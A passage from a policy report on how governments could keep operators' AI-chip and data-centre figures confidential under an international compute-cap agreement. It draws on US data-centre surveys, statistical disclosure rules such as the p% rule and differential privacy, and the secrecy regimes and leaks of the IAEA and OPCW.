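The EIA's next attempt was far more cautious. In March 2026, it launched three voluntary pilot studies of data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, buildings, servers and cooling.

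Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wanted a compulsory survey. In a March letter, Warren's office argued that a 1974 law already lets EIA demand data from major energy consumers. EIA (2026) replied that the pilots had to be voluntary because it was running them under a general clearance for testing questionnaires. It planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states by the end of September, then a compulsory national survey with full public comment.

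EIA proposed a new annual form, EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover every American data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. The agency expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking just under nine hours. At the agency's hourly rate, this would cost the average respondent about $830, so few operators could plausibly object to the expense. Comments are open until 26 January 2027, and EIA intends to run the survey later that year. The notice doesn't specify whether answering would be compulsory, and Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots.

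The agency would publish only aggregates. The confidentiality terms come from the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), a law for official statistics. Under CIPSEA, officials may use the answers only for statistical purposes unless the respondent agrees otherwise, and an employee who knowingly discloses them can go to prison for up to five years. EIA's *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017) revised the agency's pledge to respondents after a cybersecurity law required federal agencies to screen the data passing through their networks.

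CIPSEA's promise is stronger than the EU's in one respect, because it also prevents a firm's own regulators from using its survey answers to fine it. A compute declaration could not offer this protection, because the verifier has to be able to act on the figures.

Governments can also ask electricity suppliers instead of the operators. The US energy regulator has approved a proposal for a register of large loads, to which utilities would report customers that use 50 megawatts or more, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A site of that size could run roughly 30,000 H100s. Data from utilities would let a government spot large sites whose operators had failed to report, which the EU database can't do by itself. It would miss sites that generate their own power, and it wouldn't show which chips a site contained.

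### The 2021 request to chip makers

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies throughout the supply chain for business information to find bottlenecks and check whether some buyers were hoarding. It asked chip makers to report within 45 days their inventories, order backlogs and delivery times, as well as the top three customers for each product and each customer's share of sales.

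Answering was voluntary, but the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that she had other tools if companies refused. Firms could mark sensitive material as confidential and file a separate version for the public. This kept the material from being published, but the US government could still see it while preparing to subsidise chip plants run by some of their competitors.

Two of the most important recipients were foreign. TSMC of Taiwan makes chips that other companies design, including Nvidia's, and Samsung of South Korea is the largest maker of memory chips. TSMC's general counsel said it would not give away sensitive information, especially about its customers. Taiwan's economy minister supported the company, saying Taiwanese firms would not hand over customers' secrets without those customers' consent. South Korea's government complained that the request was too broad and involved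 trade secrets, and its ministers raised the matter with the US government.

Both companies answered by the deadline in early November. TSMC said its response contained no data on specific customers, and Samsung reportedly left out customer details as well. Raimondo didn't use her other tools.

The department nevertheless got much of what it needed. In January 2022 it reported that more than 150 companies had responded, including nearly every major chip maker. It published medians and general findings. The best-known finding was that the typical manufacturer that buys chips held 40 days' supply in 2019 and less than five days' in 2021.

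The question about customers failed because the secret belonged to TSMC's customers as well as to TSMC. A chip maker normally owes its customers confidentiality under contract, and a promise from the US government to the chip maker doesn't protect the customer. Cloud companies would have the same difficulty with any declaration that named the users of a data centre. They would have less trouble declaring the number of chips, because they own the chips.

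Commerce could also accept gaps because it was studying a shortage, and medians were good enough for that. A verifier checking a national cap would need more complete data. If A alone withheld its figures, 420,000 of the invented country's 1,000,000 H100-equivalents would be missing.

### The 2024 proposal for computing clusters

The Commerce Department came closest to a national chip register in September 2024, when it proposed a rule to implement President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had told companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of their large clusters. Companies would have had to notify the department every quarter if they had such a cluster, planned to acquire one within six months, or were planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations. They would then have had 30 days to answer any questions the department sent.

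A cluster counted as large if its machines shared fast network links and could together perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 101,000 H100-equivalents. If each site in the invented country were one connected cluster, A would have had to report both of its sites, and B and C would each have had to report their site in South. D's site and B's site in North, at 100,000 H100-equivalents each, would have fallen just below the threshold. The government would have had data on 750,000 of the country's 1,000,000 H100-equivalents after questioning only three of its five operators. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

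The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950. Its confidentiality clause bars officials from disclosing information that a company asks them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would be against the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully leaks such information risks a year in prison. A future president could have used this exception to release the register, or to share it with another government under an international agreement, without asking the companies.

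The department asked for comments on how often companies should report and how it should collect and store the data. Industry groups generally wanted less frequent reports and better assurances about security, since a single government file on every large American cluster would attract foreign spies. Some critics doubted that a law written to secure military supplies in the Korean War could support a permanent reporting duty for AI companies.

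The department never had to settle these questions, because President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025 and the department never issued a final rule. It had run a pilot survey in 2024, but the full scheme did not start, so nobody knows how many companies would have complied.

### Does a promise of secrecy raise reporting?

The evidence is thin, but the two schemes with known results suggest that stronger confidentiality protection does not always lead more firms to report. The EU legally required data centres to report, with full confidentiality, and 36% did. The 2021 request to chip makers was voluntary, and they found its confidentiality protection inadequate, yet nearly all the major producers submitted some information.

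Promising secrecy may still raise response rates, despite these results. The two requests differed in other ways. The 2021 request went to a small number of famous companies, and a cabinet secretary was watching who replied. The EU's went to about 2,100 sites, many run by little-known firms. As the Commission feared, publishing every site's figures might have made the EU's response rate even lower. Measuring the effect of secrecy would require asking similar firms the same questions with and without a promise of secrecy, and no government has done this.

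The new EU labels may provide a rough test of the Commission's fear that publicity puts operators off reporting, because site-level grades become public in 2027. Linklaters expects the labels to matter for green finance and public contracts, so some operators will have a new reason to report. A clear fall in reporting despite this incentive would be good evidence that the fear is justified, but a rise would be hard to interpret.

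Secrecy seems to have affected what firms included more than whether they replied. TSMC and Samsung both replied, and both protected their customers' information. Incomplete replies could be a bigger problem for a compute declaration than missing ones, because a government can identify and contact operators that haven't replied but may not notice that a reply omits a building.

Confidentiality can also make errors harder to find, because outside researchers can't check confidential figures against a site's permits or satellite images. Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies the environmental footprint of AI at VU Amsterdam, told Schmidt and Joyner how hard it is to produce any numbers from the little that is public. The Commission's 2026 proposal included automatic checks to catch mistakes as operators enter their data, but left the question of auditing to a later review. A compute agreement would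 at least have inspectors to check the figures.

Firms also have reason to wonder how long a promise will last. About two years after the EU adopted its clause, members of the European Parliament were demanding its removal, and the Commission was already making exceptions. The American proposal would have let the president lift the protection unilaterally. Governments made these promises to firms on their own territory, mostly about energy. An operator whose figures were passed to a foreign verifier would need to trust at least one more government, and the 2021 episode suggests that even close allies of the United States hesitate to trust another government with their companies' customer lists.

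## How much does publishing only totals protect?

The simplest way to limit what outsiders learn about a firm is to publish only a total that includes its figure. The public dashboard for the EU's data-centre database, for example, shows only national and EU-wide totals. Firms can't learn much about each other from a total when several of similar size contribute to it, but if one firm dominates, the second-largest can subtract its own figure and see roughly what the leader has. Statistical offices have long published totals of company data, and their rules for preventing this kind of disclosure apply to chips with little change.

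### From the chip to the country

A state could report its hardware at five levels of detail.

| Level | Example from the invented country | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | One serial number at A's site in North | What the chip is doing |
| Site | 300,000 H100-equivalents at A's site in North | Chip types and serial numbers |
| Firm | 420,000 for A | Where A keeps its chips |
| Region | 580,000 for South | How much each firm has there |
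| Country | 1,000,000 | Both the firms and the places |

B could use the site figure to estimate what A could train in North. B would learn A's overall capacity from the firm figure, but not whether enough of the chips were in one place for a single large run. A firm figure also doesn't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI points out that Google rents out much of its computing power or uses it internally for other things, so its AI lab, Google DeepMind, can't use that share. Google's total would therefore be a poor guide to what DeepMind could train.

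### Three rules for a safe total

SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of an online handbook for statistical offices, sets out the usual tests. Statisticians call each total in a table a cell. Let X be the total and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on the contributions, from largest to smallest. A cell is unsafe

- under the minimum frequency rule, if it has fewer than n contributors (usually three);
- under the (n,k)-dominance rule, if the n largest contributors supply more than k% of the total, or x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × X;
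- under the p% rule, if the total minus the two largest contributions is less than p% of the largest, or X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

The minimum frequency rule prevents only exact disclosure. A total with one contributor is that firm's figure, and if there are two, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. With three, no firm can do this alone, but two could pool their figures to work out the third's, or a financial adviser who works for both could do the same.

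The p% rule also protects against close estimates. It assumes that the most likely snoop is a competitor that knows its own figure. The second-largest contributor can make the closest estimate of the largest firm's figure by subtracting its own figure, x₂, from the total, X. The result is an upper limit, too high by the amount the smaller firms contributed. If that error is less than p% of the largest firm's true figure, the cell fails the rule.

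A dominance rule based only on the largest firm can miss cases where the second-largest firm can closely estimate the largest firm's contribution. In one of the handbook's examples, the total is 100,000 and the two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The largest firm has only half the total, so the cell passes a rule with n = 1 and k = 90. But the second firm can subtract its own contribution from the total and learn that the largest firm has at most 51,000, only 2% too high. A rule with n = 2 would prevent this disclosure, but it measures the error against the whole total and so withholds some cells unnecessarily. SDCTools therefore recommends the p% rule.

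### North fails, South passes

Here is the p% rule applied to the invented country, with p = 10.

| | North | South | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 420,000 | 580,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Largest operator | A: 300,000 | C: 170,000 | A: 420,000 |
| Second-largest | B: 100,000 | B: 160,000 | B: 260,000 |
| All others | 20,000 | 250,000 | 320,000 |
| All others, as % of the largest | 6.7% | 147% | 76% |
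| Result | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |

In North, B subtracts its own 100,000 from 420,000 and concludes that A has at most 320,000. This is only 20,000 above A's true figure, so the cell fails. It would have passed the minimum frequency rule, since A, B and E all have chips there. In South, B can conclude only that C has at most 420,000, which is well over twice C's true figure.

The national total also passes the p% rule, although it failed the old American safe harbour for information exchanges because A supplies 42% of it. The safe harbour depended on the largest firm's share, whereas the p% rule depends on how closely B could estimate A's figure. B can work out only that A's figure is at most 740,000, a limit too loose to help B much.

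The result for North depends on treating A as one contributor. Suppose A held its site through two subsidiaries with 150,000 each. If the statisticians counted them separately, the two largest contributions would be 150,000 each and the remainder would be 120,000, or 80% of the largest. The cell would pass, even though B would still know that A had at most 320,000. SDCTools therefore tells statisticians to add up each company's branches before applying the rules.

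A could also agree to publication. The p% rule would then protect B, the largest operator that had not agreed. A could subtract its own 300,000 from the North total and work out that B has no more than 120,000. That is 20% above B's actual number, so the rule would allow the total to be published. Some firms might accept this. OpenAI, for example, already publishes its total power capacity.

SDCTools says that statisticians must keep the value of p secret. If B knew that p was 10 and that the government had withheld North's total because it failed the test, B could infer that the smaller operators there together had less than a tenth of A's capacity. Keeping p secret might be difficult under an international agreement, because the negotiators would have to agree on a value or let each state choose its own.

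### Withholding North is not enough

If the government leaves North out but publishes South and the national total, anyone can subtract 580,000 from 1,000,000 to get North's 420,000. Statisticians prevent this by withholding a second figure, even though it would be safe to publish by itself. The invented country has only two regions, so it would have to withhold South as well and publish only the national total. With more regions, it could withhold two and publish the rest.

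Under the p% rule, the lowest upper limit that outsiders can derive for a withheld total must exceed the true total by at least (p/100) × x₁ − (X − x₁ − x₂). For North, this is 30,000 − 20,000 = 10,000, so outsiders should not be able to establish that the region has less than 430,000.

Withholding cells can remove much of a table. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for its quarterly census of jobs and wages, which covers more than 10 million workplaces. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Bureau withholds about 60% of roughly 3.6 million statistics. Even this may not be enough, because individual states can publish their own tables from the same data, and someone who combined a state's table with the national ones might be able to recover a withheld figure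 for a different state.

Compute declarations would have the same weakness if several agencies published related figures. If an energy ministry released South's data-centre capacity, readers could work out North's from the published total, even if the officials responsible for the declaration had withheld both.

### Growth between two totals

A total that is safe by itself can still expose a firm when the next one comes out. In the earlier example, A added 60,000 H100-equivalents in North in 90 days. If no other operator changed its capacity, the national total rose from 940,000 to 1,000,000. Both totals pass the p% rule comfortably, but the difference between them equals A's expansion.

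B would still have to work out that the new chips were A's. B knows the chips aren't its own, and satellite images or gossip about deliveries might rule out some of the others. The total, in turn, gives the exact size of an expansion that an image might miss.

Ireland's Central Statistics Office (2026) publishes the total electricity use of the country's data centres by quarter. The total rose from 1,069 gigawatt-hours in the last quarter of 2021 to 1,194 in the first quarter of 2022, an increase in average power use from about 484 to 553 megawatts. The table doesn't identify the sites responsible, but a single large one could account for the whole 69-megawatt increase. Someone with a list of the sites that opened that winter could narrow down the candidates.

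Officials could apply the disclosure rules to changes in the total as well as to the total itself. A's expansion would fail those rules because only one operator contributed to the change. Officials could then withhold the new total until at least three operators had added or removed chips, but a verifier would have to wait for the figure. Publishing once a year instead of every 90 days would also help, because more firms would have added or removed chips between totals.

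### Rounding, bands and delay

Coarse enough rounding can make an unsafe total safe. Rounded to the nearest 50,000, North's total is 400,000, so the true figure lies between 375,000 and 425,000. B could then put A at no more than 325,000, which is 8.3% too high and still fails at p = 10. Rounded to the nearest 100,000, the total is still 400,000, but the true figure could be as high as 450,000. B's limit for A rises to 350,000, which is 16.7% too high, and the cell passes. The government would also have to round South's total, or anyone could recover North's by subtraction.

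Rounding hardly matters to a verifier when a country is far below its cap, but it does when the country is close. Suppose the invented country grew to 1,060,000 H100-equivalents, still below its cap of 1,100,000. Rounded to the nearest 100,000, its total would be 1,100,000. The true figure could then be anything between 1,050,000 and 1,150,000, so the verifier couldn't tell whether the country was complying. To be sure of passing, the country would have to stay below 1,050,000 and leave 50,000 of its allowance unused, as much as E's entire stock.

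Bands avoid this if one of them ends exactly at the cap. The country could declare a total between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000, and the verifier would know that the declared chips were within the limit, but not how far below it. With an exact total of 1,000,000, the verifier knows that a hidden site would put the country over the cap only if it held more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. With the band, a much smaller hidden site might be enough, so the verifier would have to search for smaller sites, which are harder to find.

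Delay protects a figure differently, by letting it go out of date. AI companies have been expanding so fast that a year-old total would be of limited use to a rival, but also to a verifier. If the invented country kept adding 60,000 every 90 days, it would reach its cap in 150 days. A verifier that received each total a year late would learn this a year after it happened, when the country could already be more than 240,000 over the cap.

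These drawbacks arise only if the verifier sees the same figures as the public. A government could send the exact total to the verifier promptly and publish a rounded one later. Operators would then rely on the verifier to keep the exact total confidential, as well as on the difficulty of working out their individual figures from a total.

### Adding noise

Statisticians can also add a random number, called noise, to a total before they publish it. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise is enough. A publication method meets the standard if adding or removing any one contributor's data would barely change the probability of any given result. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for data from the 2020 census.

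The noise has to be in proportion to the sensitivity, which is the most that one contributor could change the total. Seeman, Sexton and Pujol (2023), in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, use a version in which the noise follows a bell curve and the privacy loss is

ρ = Δ² / 2σ²

Here Δ is the sensitivity, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and a smaller ρ means better protection.

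If the rules assume that no operator has more than 500,000 H100-equivalents and set ρ at 0.5, then σ is also 500,000. An attacker trying to tell whether the total included A, and accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, would detect A at most 26% of the time. That is decent protection, but this much noise makes the total too inaccurate to be useful. If the true total were 1,000,000, the published one would exceed the 1,100,000 cap about 42% of the time.

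Publishing totals repeatedly weakens the protection, because the privacy losses add up. Four totals a year at ρ = 0.5 each would give an annual loss of 2. To keep the annual loss at 0.5, the government would have to double the noise in each total, to a standard deviation of 1,000,000.

Another option is to cap each operator's contribution before calculating the total. With a cap of 100,000, the noise would shrink to a fifth of its size, but the total before noise would be only 450,000. Seeman and colleagues note that the choice for data like these is between too much noise and too much bias.

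Their own solution gives larger firms weaker protection. It splits each record into smaller pieces and adds just enough noise to hide one piece. In the invented country, with pieces of 50,000, E would be one piece and A would be nine. The noise would have a standard deviation of 50,000 and would cause a false reading above the cap only about 2% of the time. But the privacy loss grows with the square of the number of pieces, so the loss for A, the operator with the most to hide, would be 81 times the loss for E.

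*Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) warns that such losses easily become unacceptable when the largest record is several orders of magnitude bigger than the others. It proposes a method in which the loss grows more slowly than the size of the record. AI clusters vary in size by about this much. Under the MIRI draft, a register could include both a cluster just above 16 H100-equivalents and a site with 300,000.

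Webb and colleagues object that rules that openly protect some firms less than others are hard to defend as policy. They also think that hiding whether a firm is in the data is usually the wrong goal for business statistics, since everyone knows the big firms exist. Their method instead makes it hard to distinguish a firm's true figure from others in a band around it. They recommend a band based on square roots, which is wider for large firms in absolute terms but narrower as a percentage. With one possible setting, E's 50,000 could be anything from about 39,000 to 62,000, and A's 420,000 anything from about 388,000 to 453,000. Hiding a difference of some 30,000 takes far less noise than hiding A's entire figure.

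This seems the most promising kind of noise for a compute declaration, although it was designed for tables of jobs and wages. Any noisy total near a cap would still be a problem for a verifier. If a state published a total of 1,090,000 chips' worth of capacity and inspectors later found 1,150,000, the state could blame the noise. A trusted party would have to keep the exact figure to settle the dispute.

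### Totals and ranges in the chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention has combined national totals with rough figures for individual plants since it took effect in 1997. Its Schedule 3 lists chemicals such as phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon but industry also makes in large amounts. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires each state to declare how much of each Schedule 3 chemical it produced, imported and exported in the previous year, and to break down the trade by partner country.

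States must also declare each plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical, with its owner and address. They only have to report the amount produced there as one of five ranges, which start at 30, 200, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes.

Sites become open to routine inspection above 200 tonnes, where the second range also begins. The inspectorate can therefore generally tell from the range whether it may visit, without knowing the plant's exact output. Plants that make certain other chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine have a similar arrangement, with a range that starts at 200 tonnes and inspections above that amount.

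Other governments can request the list of Schedule 3 sites. They receive the names, owners, addresses and chemicals, but the annex does not require the inspectorate to send them the production ranges. Under an AI agreement on this model, other governments would learn where the data centres were and who ran them, but not even their approximate capacity. This would protect operators from commercial rivals better than it would protect them from missile attacks.

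The national totals have a gap that a statistical office would notice. The annex makes no exception for a country with only one producer of a chemical, whose output would then be the national figure. (How the inspectorate handles confidential data is a separate matter.)

Ranges this wide couldn't replace a national total for chips. If the invented country declared its eight sites in tenfold ranges, six would fall between 100,000 and 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and two between 10,000 and 100,000. The country's total could then be anywhere from 620,000 to 6,200,000, so the ranges wouldn't show whether it was under a cap of 1,100,000. The ranges would be useful for deciding which sites to inspect.

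### Few operators and very large sites

The American jobs census withholds more than half of its cells, even though it has millions of contributors. AI computing would have far fewer contributors. Epoch AI found that five companies own 71% of the world's capacity, and most countries would have fewer large operators than the United States. Many national totals would probably fail the p% rule, and some would fail the minimum frequency rule. A small country could hide its operators' figures by publishing a joint total with its neighbours, but that total couldn't show whether each country is under its own cap.

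Large sites make the problem worse over time. A new data centre can add tens of thousands of chips at once, and most of the rise in the total then comes from one firm's project. In an industry of small workshops, many firms expand a little each quarter, so each firm's change is hard to pick out from the total.

Rivals also already have unusually good information about one another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips of each model the largest cloud companies own. SDCTools has a version of the p% rule for cases like this, where the second-largest firm can already estimate the smaller firms' combined contribution to within q%. Under that version, a cell is unsafe if the smaller firms together contribute less than (p/q) × x₁.

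In the invented country, A has 420,000 and the smaller firms C, D and E together have 320,000. With p = 10, the total becomes unsafe if B can estimate the three firms' combined capacity to within about 13%. Epoch AI's estimates for individual companies are usually less precise than that, but a cloud company that negotiates with the same chip suppliers and builders as its rivals might do better.

Cryptography that computes a total without revealing the inputs would not solve this problem, because B needs only the total and its own figure to do the subtraction.

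### What a verifier can do with a bare total

A single national figure is very hard to check because it gives inspectors no list of sites to visit or sample at random. They could compare the figure with outside estimates, but those would miss quite large lies. If C hid its site with 150,000 H100-equivalents, the country would declare 1,000,000 instead of the true 1,150,000. That 13% understatement is well within the usual error of estimates from satellite images.

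Trade totals are easier to check because two states report the same shipments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the chemical treaty's inspectorate, compares each exporter's figure with the importer's. It counts a discrepancy if one state declares a trade above the reporting threshold and the other doesn't declare it, or if their figures differ by more than the threshold. In states' declarations for 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers above the threshold (70%) had discrepancies (OPCW, 2025). The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives almost the same rate for 2019 (581 of 817).

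A mismatch doesn't show which state is wrong, or whether any chemicals have gone missing. Discrepancies are so common that a real diversion could easily look like another bookkeeping error. Chips are easier to count than tonnes of a chemical in a mixture, so declarations of chip exports and imports might match better. But a verifier could use them to check a country's total only if it also knew the opening stock and how many chips the country had scrapped or sent abroad. It would also need to know the chip types to convert the number of chips into H100-equivalents, the unit used for the total.

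More detailed declarations give inspectors more to check. Of the OPCW's 200 industrial inspections in 2024, 108 ended with a recommendation that the state add information to its declaration. Errors in the declarations also led to three inspections at plants that turned out not to qualify. In Syria's case, OPCW investigators questioned gaps and inconsistencies in its chemical weapons declaration, and Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility and four research sites. The investigators would have found few inconsistencies in a bare total.

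Even if the public sees only a national total, someone has to keep the site-by-site figures behind it in a form that inspectors can test.

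## Who could be trusted to hold the detailed records?

A custodian of chip records would need records detailed enough to satisfy inspectors, and operators would need to trust it not to leak them. Nuclear and chemical companies have faced this problem for decades. International agencies hold sensitive information about their plants under detailed secrecy rules, and enough is publicly known about some of the leaks to learn from them.

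### Possible custodians

The simplest choice is a national authority that keeps the site-by-site register and passes on only summaries. In the invented country, a ministry would hold every operator's entries and tell the verifier only that they add up to 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. Operators would give up little confidentiality, because their government collects the figures anyway. The verifier would have more reason to worry, because a ministry that knew of an undeclared site could leave it out of the total.

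Nuclear safeguards use this arrangement but add an outside check. Under the model agreement in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), each state runs its own accounting system for nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tests the results with its own measurements.

An international agency could instead hold the full register for every country. It could spot errors that no national authority would see, such as the same serial number in two countries. But a single break-in could expose every operator in the world.

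Regional bodies are a compromise. The European Atomic Energy Community has its own nuclear inspectors, and the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Safeguards Agreement* (1998) is an agreement between the Community, its member states and the IAEA. Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and vice versa. Because the agency has only two members, each can retaliate if the other leaks its records. The threat of retaliation deters leaks best when both countries have firms with a similar amount to lose.

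Chip makers already use a private clearing house, the industry-run World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which collects sales figures from its members and publishes totals. Members cooperate because they want to know the size of the market, and they would gain little by misreporting. But an operator in a country close to its cap might gain a lot by misreporting, and a clearing house has no power to inspect anyone. On the other hand, firms could write penalties for leaks into their contract with a clearing house, which they can't do with a government.

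It is also possible to arrange things so that no single party can read the records. An operator could encrypt its entries and split the key among several holders. The best-known method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses simple geometry. Suppose the key is the number 7. The operator picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives each of three holders one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One holder alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that one point gives no hint at all.)

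If hackers had a 10% chance each year of breaking into any one holder, independently of the others, they would have a 2.8% chance of getting at least two of the three points. Requiring all three points would reduce this to 0.1%, but then any holder could block an inspection by refusing to cooperate. With a two-out-of-three rule, the points could go to the declaring state, the verifier and a neutral body. The verifier would need one other holder to open a record, and could turn to the neutral body if the declaring state refused. Once two holders have opened a record, though, they can both copy it.

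### The nuclear agency's rules

The IAEA's secrecy rules date from its safeguards system of the 1960s, which the NPT Briefing Book reprints. Staff could disclose an industrial secret only to the Director General and colleagues whom the Director General had authorised to know it. The 1972 model agreement kept the duty to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and Article 5 of Iran's agreement with the IAEA contains the same words.

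The model agreement bars the agency from passing what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except its Board of Governors and staff who need the information. The board is currently made up of 35 governments. The agency may give them only the information it must share to do its job, but it can hardly report a suspected violation without giving some details.

Under the agreement, the agency may also ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can insist that inspectors read especially sensitive plant designs on the state's premises. These documents normally stay at the plant under an IAEA seal, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). A state can also ask for a separate accounting zone around a commercially sensitive step in a process, so that inspectors can account for the material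 entering and leaving it.

The agency's standard arrangements still let it publish the approximate amount of nuclear material in a country and the names and locations of the facilities that hold it. The equivalent for chips would be to publish a national total and the address of every site.

In the 1990s, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and more information. The board was concerned that strict confidentiality rules should accompany the new powers, according to IAEA records. Article 15 of the protocol therefore requires a "stringent regime" against disclosure, with rules on handling information, conditions of employment and breaches. The board has to approve this regime and review it periodically. (The protocol also provides for managed access, which lets a site hide agreed things from visiting inspectors.)

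The agency's staff must act independently as well as keep secrets. Its statute forbids them to seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency. Iran's state news agency, IRNA (2021), quoted that passage in a complaint about leaks.

### Refusing an inspector

A state can also object to individual inspectors. Under the model agreement, the Director General sends the state each candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to answer. It can withdraw its consent later, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the board. The Additional Protocol gives states less control, because an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months.

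A country's right to reject inspectors protects secrets but can also weaken inspections. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, condemned the decision and said they made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran.

An operator would care more about a chip inspector's former employers than about her nationality. The model agreement allows for "other particulars as may be relevant", so a compute agreement could require a list of each inspector's past employers and shareholdings. But only the state can object to an inspector. If an operator feared that an inspector would pass its figures to a former employer, it would have to persuade its government to object, and the government might be saving its objections for suspected spies.

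### The chemical agency's rules

The OPCW deals with a larger and more varied industry. The chemical treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* makes the OPCW's Director-General primarily responsible for protecting such information. Each post has a written description of the confidential information its holder may see. A state receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential information about it. Inspectors may not record things they happen to see that are unrelated to the treaty.

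Where possible, the OPCW must store information in a form that doesn't identify the plant. This rule would work poorly for data centres. If the agency replaced A's name with a code, anyone who saw an entry for 300,000 H100-equivalents in the invented country would still know it was A's site in North, because no other site there is nearly as large.

*OPCW Policy on Confidentiality* (OPCW, 2017) sorts confidential information into three levels. The chip equivalents in the last column are only suggestions.

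| Level | Likely harm from disclosure | Example from chemicals | Possible equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state or firm | General reports on inspection results | National total |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished information about production processes | Capacity of each site |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | A list of customers and the amounts each one bought | Tenants and planned chip transfers |

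The state that supplies information to the OPCW chooses the information's confidentiality level. Documents such as site plans and customer lists usually don't have to leave the plant. Inspectors read them there, so the OPCW keeps no copy that could leak.

The OPCW can share even highly classified information with members that the treaty entitles to see it. It routinely passes on states' declarations, within limits that the treaty sets for each kind of plant. Governments that receive declarations must protect them according to their classification level. If the OPCW asks, these governments must also explain how they handle the information and name the people who received it.

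The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people can read the records. Suppose each person with access to a file has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. With 20 readers, the chance of a leak that year is about 2%. With 500 readers, fewer than three for each of the OPCW's 193 member states, it is about 39%.

### Leaks from Vienna and The Hague

On 2 December 2020, Iran told the IAEA in a confidential letter that it planned to install three more cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) at its Natanz enrichment plant. The agency included this in a report to its member states, according to Press TV (2020). Reuters published details of the report on 4 December, according to Financial Tribune's *IAEA Slammed for Breach of Confidentiality*.

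Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that news of a confidential IAEA report came out before members of the board could find the report. He explained in Tasnim's *Iran Pledges Legal Action on Leakage of IAEA Confidential Report* (2020) that the IAEA puts such reports on an internal site that only its member states can open. The agency has more than 170 members, so this does not restrict access much. Iran had already asked the agency to put less detail in its reports. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* also reported the ambassador's threat to go to court.

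These accounts rely heavily on one angry government, but the Reuters story shows that the leak was real. It also shows that a secrecy duty on the agency's staff achieves little when scores of embassies receive the same document. The leak revealed a plan to add equipment at a named site, and a transfer notice under the MIRI draft would contain the same kind of information.

In September 2026, Iran made a more serious accusation. It said that earlier breaches at the IAEA had exposed information that others later used to sabotage its nuclear facilities, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). Iran has an interest in blaming the agency, and foreign intelligence services had other ways to study its plants. But even without proof, a state may reduce its cooperation because it believes that inspections help saboteurs.

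The OPCW's best-known leak came from its investigation of a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. An internal engineering assessment that disagreed with the official findings appeared online in 2019. In February 2020, the OPCW announced that an inquiry had found that two former inspectors had breached their confidentiality obligations. Their supporters regarded them as whistleblowers. A custodian of chip records could face the same dispute if an employee leaked a file to show that the agency had ignored a hidden data centre.

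All of these leaks concerned weapons or political disputes. No equally prominent case has emerged of a company losing a trade secret to a competitor through either agency, even though the OPCW carries out about 200 industrial inspections a year. The absence of such a case is encouraging but not conclusive, because a company might never discover a leak and would have little reason to publicise it.

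### Spying on Iraq

In the worst known failure, a government used inspections as cover for its own spying. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid much of the evidence, so UNSCOM needed help from national intelligence agencies. It also depended on experts whom governments lent to the UN and kept paying.

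In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. In March, *The Washington Post* reported that American technicians had installed equipment for UNSCOM to relay pictures from its monitoring cameras, and had hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. According to the newspaper, UNSCOM's leaders did not know about the antennas. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, said he had approved intelligence work only for disarmament.

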